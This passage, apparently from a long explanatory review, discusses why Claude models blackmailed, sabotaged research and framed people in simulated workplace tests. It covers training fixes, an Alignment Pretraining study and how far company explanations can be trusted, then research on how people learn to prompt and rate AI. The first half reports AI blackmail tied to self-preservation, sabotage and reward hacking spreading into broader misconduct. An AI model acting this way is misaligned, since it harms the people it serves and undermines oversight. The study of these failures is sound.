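The researchers concluded that the third was largely responsible. Safety training had included hardly any examples of a model using tools, so in this unfamiliar situation the model may have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction often does.

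Several results fit this explanation. In a similar test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that safety training had improved the character called Claude more than AI characters in general. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced misconduct, although the stories were not about blackmail. Training on a large set of such stories and documents about Claude's principles reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. When Anthropic ran a smaller version of its later training on a smaller model, misconduct fell slightly and then levelled off.

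These results support the claim that safety training had a gap. They are weaker evidence about where the blackmail came from, because training can reduce a behavior without reversing its cause. For example, stories about kind AI systems might reduce blackmail even if the model had learned it from thrillers about people.

The second possible cause also remains more plausible than Kutasov and colleagues suggest. They reject it partly because further reinforcement learning improved behaviour, but they ran that training on tasks chosen to discourage harm. The improvement is therefore little evidence about the effect of training on coding and other skills. Anthropic's earlier research found that learning to cheat on coding tasks could cause much broader misconduct.

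The researchers also struggled to predict how training examples would affect the model when they tried to repair it. They first took what they called an obvious step and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on situations similar to the tests, with answers in which it resisted the temptation to misbehave. The table shows the average rate of misconduct in three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime).

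| Training examples added | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| The model resists temptation (about 30 million tokens) | 15% |
| The model resists and explains its ethical reasons | 3% |
| The same, with about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| The model advises users who face ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | About 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to match Claude's principles | 19% |

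The researchers were surprised that so many examples of the right action achieved so little. Training on conversations in which the model only advised a user who faced a difficult choice worked about as well as training on the largest set of direct examples, with one twenty-eighth of the text. The researchers think the reasons in the answers mattered more than the actions. The final rewrite of the answers supports this view, since it was meant to make them express Claude's principles better. But it may have improved the answers in other ways too, and the researchers say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

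### Do stories about bad AI make bad AI?

The most direct test of Anthropic's explanation would be to remove text about dangerous AI from a model's initial training and see whether the model still resorts to blackmail. This would be extremely expensive for a model like Claude, but researchers outside Anthropic tried it on a small scale and published the results in January 2026 as *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens.

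One version used ordinary text. For another, the researchers removed most text about AI and negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human beings, which together made up about 9% of the total. The last two used ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly in one version and well in the other. The researchers then gave each model thousands of dilemmas with one good option and one bad one. The artificial documents covered the situations in only some of these dilemmas.

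| Initial training text | Bad choices, situations covered by the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The results support Anthropic's general idea, since training text about AI clearly affected these models' choices. The evidence that bad examples do harm is less consistent. Removing text about AI helped, but the removed text included neutral and favourable descriptions, so losing the frightening stories may not fully explain the improvement. Adding documents about badly behaved AI had no effect on the model's choices in situations the documents didn't cover. Even in situations they did cover, the model scored only 51%, about the same as choosing at random.

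The researchers then gave all four models the same instruction and safety training. Afterwards, the model trained on extra documents about bad AI made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in later training. However, when they added the bad documents only near the end of initial training, some of the harm lasted.

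The benefit of good examples was more durable. After later training, and with a system prompt telling the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. This fits Anthropic's success with stories. But these were small models choosing between two written options, and the researchers could afford only one run of each version. The experiment makes it more believable that a large model could learn to blackmail from training text about AI, but it doesn't show that Claude did.

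Anthropic was less careful in its public summary of the findings. In *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Palat quotes a post on X in which the company said it believed the source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The technical account gives good evidence that later training failed to prevent the blackmail, but it presents science fiction only as the most likely origin.

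Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. The score means less for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic had trained both on situations similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, a later model without this training. Anthropic's follow-up in summer 2026 covered a wider range of simulated workplaces and again found worrying behaviour in AI models.

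### How far to trust the companies' explanations

Companies have evidence that nobody else can get. Only OpenAI could compare how often each of ChatGPT's personalities mentioned goblins or look up its reward scores, and only Anthropic could retrain Claude with different examples. An outside researcher who suspected the Nerdy personality could have shown that its prompt led ChatGPT to mention goblins, but not that a reward had encouraged this.

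Companies also decide which experiments to run, which results to publish and when to stop looking. They have a reason to prefer explanations that blame something other than their own judgement, such as a single employee, old code or the internet. Those explanations may still be true, and OpenAI's second account of the GPT-4o update is quite critical of the company's own decisions. But an explanation needs more evidence when it suits the company and outsiders can't check it.

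A company can often repair a model without finding out what went wrong. OpenAI could fix GPT-4o's sycophancy by restoring the old version, no matter what had caused it, and could filter out goblins no matter why they had appeared. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence for the company's explanation of the problem, unless the company used that explanation to predict something that other explanations would not. Once the product works again, the company has little commercial reason to confirm the cause with an expensive training run.

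These cases also can't show how often training has unplanned effects, because they were all likely to be noticed. Goblins are odd and easy to count, antisemitic posts cause immediate outrage, and Anthropic was testing for misconduct when it found the blackmail. If an update made a model slightly more confident in its mistakes or slightly less helpful to people who write in dialect, users would be unlikely to notice, and the company would notice only if it measured that behavior. Companies may also be less likely to publish an investigation that found no cause. Unplanned changes are therefore probably more common and harder to explain than the public record suggests.

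Companies could correct some of this bias by comparing every new model with the previous one on a broad, fixed set of prompts and publishing all the large differences, including those they can't explain. Outside researchers could choose some of the prompts and keep them secret until the test. These comparisons would still miss changes that appear only in long conversations or unusual situations, but the results would no longer depend on whether a change was funny or offensive enough to attract attention.

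## Do people get better at steering AI systems with practice or instruction?

Users can change a prompt and see a new result within seconds, whereas they can't retrain a model to find out why it behaved as it did. People should therefore be able to learn prompting by doing it. The best evidence that they do comes from an experiment with text-to-image generators.

### Ten attempts at the same picture

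*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) analysed the work of 1,893 people who took part online in December 2023. Each person saw one of 15 target pictures, such as a photograph of a building, and had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts that would make an image generator reproduce it. The generator had no memory of earlier attempts. Participants earned $4, plus $8 if their best image put them in the top 20%.

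The researchers randomly assigned each participant to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with a hidden step in which GPT-4 rewrote each prompt. Participants didn't know which version they had. The researchers scored each prompt by generating ten images from it and using a neural network to measure how similar each image was to the target, with identical images scoring 1.

People who used DALL-E 3 without having their prompts deliberately rewritten scored 0.0164 higher on average than people who used DALL-E 2. The difference is about a fifth of a standard deviation, so the two groups' scores overlapped heavily. The DALL-E 3 users' prompts were also 24% longer, and the gap in length grew from attempt to attempt. The extra words were probably not padding, since nouns and adjectives made up almost the same share of both groups' prompts.

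The higher scores could have come from the better model or from better prompts. To separate the two, the researchers ran each group's prompts on both models:

total gain = (old prompts on new model − old prompts on old model) + (new prompts on new model − old prompts on new model)

The first part measures what the model contributed by keeping the prompts the same, and the second measures what users contributed by adapting while the model stayed the same. The table compares the score for each combination of prompts and model with the score for DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 2.

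| Who wrote the prompts | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | – | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 (not significant) | +0.0164 |

The model contributed 0.0084, or 51% of the gain, and the users contributed the rest. This split is rough, because the significance test for the users' part (p = 0.024) implies a margin of error from about 0.001 to 0.015. The users could have contributed anywhere from a small fraction of the gain to most of it.

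Users wrote their first prompt before seeing any results, so if they were learning from the images, the two groups' prompts should have started out similar and diverged later. The growing gap in length fits this. However, DALL-E 3 users already produced closer matches on their first attempt, and that part of their lead presumably came from the model.

The hidden rewriting erased 58% of the gain from DALL-E 3. GPT-4 often added details or changed the meaning of a prompt, which may produce a more attractive picture but doesn't help someone copy a particular one. MIT Sloan's *Study*, a summary of the experiment for business readers, wrongly describes this as a 58% drop in performance, since people whose prompts were rewritten still did better than those with DALL-E 2. The people whose prompts were rewritten also had a harder time learning. Someone who found an extra tree in the picture could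 not have known that GPT-4 had asked for it, and might have tried to fix a prompt that was fine.

Weaker performers gained more from the better model, but the researchers found no clear sign that the benefit of adapting prompts depended on skill. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that the best prompters were people who could express ideas clearly in everyday language, not software engineers.

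The task was unusually good for learning because the target stayed on the screen and participants could see how far off they were. Users in the Oxford medical trial had nothing comparable to check a chatbot's advice against. Eaman Jahani cautioned that the findings apply to tasks with a clear measure of success and may not hold for open-ended ones.

### Skill without an explanation

Participants in the picture experiment adapted to a model without knowing which one it was. They only needed to notice which prompts worked better and write more like those. Their pictures got closer to the target, so they had gained some control, but they may not have known why their prompts worked.

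Detailed prompts that produced closer matches on DALL-E 3 gave no significant advantage on DALL-E 2, so a user who reasonably concluded from DALL-E 3 that detail helps in general would have been wrong. The researchers can't fully explain the improvement either, because they compared whole prompts and don't know whether length, word choice or structure made the difference.

A person who learns by trial and error may therefore have to start again when the model changes, as users of "think step by step" did when newer models began reasoning without it. Jahani and colleagues' method could also test whether people have learned more than a set of successful phrases. Before running the prompts on the other model, researchers could ask participants which ones would still work and why.

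### Users now leave more unsaid

Everyday prompts have changed in a different direction. *How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all taken from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared publicly. Language models labelled the prompts, and the researchers checked the labels.

Among prompts that asked for a task, the share that named the action, such as "translate" or "summarise", fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. In the rest, the model had to infer the action, as when a user pastes in code without an instruction or types only "to English". The 2025 sample contained more follow-up messages, which can rely on what came before, but this doesn't explain the whole change, because the share also fell among opening messages, from 67.6% to 55.4%.

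Šekrst and Karlić suggest that users have learned how much a model can work out for itself. This is plausible, but the comparison covers only what people typed, not whether they got what they wanted. Many people also started using ChatGPT between 2023 and 2025, so the average could have changed even if nobody's habits did. And people may share unusual or entertaining conversations more often than routine ones.

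Users' better understanding of models and models' better handling of vague prompts partly overlap as explanations. If models have become better at inferring requests, a user who stops spelling them out has learned something true about the model, even if only how little detail it needs. But a user who has always written careless prompts would also get better results now, without having learned anything.

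Running the prompts from each year on models from both years would help distinguish these possibilities. If the shorter prompts fail on the old model but work on the new one, users have adjusted correctly. If they work on both, people in 2023 were writing more than they needed to. If longer prompts still get clearly better answers from the new model, users are now leaving too much out.

The change also only partly fits the idea that people treat a chatbot as a person. Words such as "please" and "thank you" fell from 16.2% of requests in 2023 to 10.9% in 2025, but users also left more unsaid, as people do with a colleague who already knows what they mean.

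Šekrst and Karlić found the opposite trends in a preliminary look at prompts associated with a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, so people who take a special interest in prompting may be changing their habits in a different direction. Both habits could be sensible, since a short request may be enough for a routine translation, but a model can't infer an unusual requirement that the user never mentions.

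### Training people to state what they want

Ma, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, tested whether novices can learn to leave fewer requirements out of their prompts. They showed 30 novices examples of a working application, such as a travel adviser or a customised game of noughts and crosses, and asked them to write a prompt that would recreate it. The score was the average of the percentage of the application's requirements that the prompt stated correctly and the percentage that appeared in GPT-4o's output.

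Half of the participants then spent 40 minutes practising how to state requirements. A chatbot compared their descriptions with an answer key and hinted at what was missing or wrong. The system could also show what a vague requirement might lead to, such as a version of Tetris in which the pieces moved upwards because the requirement was only "use keys to move pieces". The other half watched a 20-minute video on standard prompting techniques and practised with ChatGPT. Everyone then took a second test with different applications.

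The average score of the group trained in stating requirements rose from 21.9% to 40.9%, a gain of 19.1 percentage points. The other group gained only 0.7 points, or 7.3 points when the researchers ran its final prompts through a popular tool for improving prompts. The tool could add common features, but it never added an unusual one, such as crossing out the winning cells, unless the user had asked for it.

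These results suggest that people still need to write clear requests when they use more capable models. When the researchers ran the same prompts on o3-mini, a stronger model, the trained group's gain grew to 23 points, while the other group's was only two. With GPT-4o, prompts that left out more requirements tended to produce worse applications (a correlation of −0.49), but the number of inaccurate requirements made almost no difference. A model can apparently correct an inaccurate requirement more easily than it can fill in a missing one.

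Trained participants also responded better to disappointing output. When they could revise a prompt after seeing ChatGPT's response, eight of the 15 changed the requirements in the prompt, and only one of the eight made a wrong change. In the other group, only two changed the requirements, and most of the rest altered the wording or left the prompt alone.

Participants were still far from mastering the task after training, with a best score of 63%. They left out fewer requirements than before but got slightly more wrong. They also spent 19 minutes on the final test, compared with 14 for the other group, so some of the gain may have come from extra effort.

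The experiment can't show exactly what made the training work, because the groups differed in both the subject they studied and the feedback they received. One group got feedback based on an answer key, while the other had to learn from ChatGPT's unpredictable replies. Ma and colleagues suspect that reliable feedback was crucial. If so, people will learn much less from ordinary practice with a chatbot, since they have no answer key for what they want.

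### When an explanation doesn't help

The trained participants learned to describe a goal, which requires little knowledge of how a language model works. Teaching people how the system works was less successful in an experiment by Rismani and colleagues, in which 48 people used a writing assistant designed to make mistakes. Participants who had learned how the assistant worked did not differ significantly from the others in how often they requested, accepted or edited suggestions, or in how many instructions they gave.

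People who understood the system better sometimes wrote more descriptive instructions. One asked the assistant to use positive language to show that the writer was "motivated and detail-oriented", while someone in the other group wrote only "use positive language". Yet the first group's letters contained more errors, by 0.67 standard deviations. That is a moderate effect, but with so few people the true difference could be very small or very large.

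Participants in both groups noticed that suggestions contained mistakes, so the group that accepted more faulty suggestions was not unaware of the problem. In interviews, people said they chose suggestions that sounded like something they would write or that fitted the sentence they had started. Knowing how the assistant produced a suggestion helped them little with either judgement. The researchers found no sign that the imbalance in native English speakers explained the difference between the groups, though a check on 48 people could easily miss an effect.

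### Teaching raters what the algorithm assumes

Raters have less chance than users to learn from practice, because they seldom see how their choices affect a model. Developers could instead teach them how the training algorithm will interpret those choices. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simple driving game. A vehicle lost one point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules, then chose between two short routes at a time. An algorithm that wasn't given the point values then estimated them from the participants' choices.

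To do this, the algorithm has to assume something about how people choose. One common assumption is that they compare the points earned along each route. Those points then serve as the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula.

Another is that they compare the quality of the decisions. This uses "regret", the number of points a route loses compared with the best possible play:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret of A − regret of B))

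Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from its destination, with only one coin nearby. Route A goes three moves in the wrong direction and collects the coin, for −2 points. Route B goes three moves towards the destination, for −3. A rater who compares points should choose A 73% of the time. But A leaves the vehicle nine moves from its destination, so it can finish with at most 39 points, compared with 44 for B. A's regret is therefore 5 and B's is 0, so a rater who compares regret should choose B more than 99% of the time. An algorithm designed for raters who compare points would model this choice incorrectly, and might assign value to the squares along route B themselves.

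Without training, people's choices fitted the second assumption better. Similarly, many people who taught the virtual dogs used praise to say that a move was right. The researchers then trained groups of ten people to calculate either points or regret and to choose accordingly. Each group's choices moved significantly towards the rule it had learned.

The lesson didn't always carry over to another game. The researchers taught people with the driving game, then asked them to judge routes in a spaceship game. Those who had learned to count points still did so, but those who had learned to calculate regret chose no differently from untrained people. The regret group also reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect that the calculations tired them. Their choices may also have had less room to change, because untrained people already tended to judge decisions.

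Following the rule also didn't guarantee a better result. In the driving game, people who had learned to count points did so, but the algorithm learned comparatively poor behaviour from their choices. The researchers attribute this to the method itself, because different sets of points can be consistent with the same choices.

These lessons matter more for rating an AI system's steps through a long task than for rating single chatbot answers, where the two assumptions are largely equivalent. Real raters also have no official list of points, so a developer who taught them a rule might get more consistent choices without learning what the raters wanted.

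Changing the question is easier than training people, but it had less effect. With nine people in each group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices slightly towards counting points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making made no significant difference. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked which path people would prefer "to start with", to get them to consider both the points earned and how promising the vehicle's final position was. The question had no significant effect of this kind, but significantly shifted people towards judging the quality of the decisions instead.
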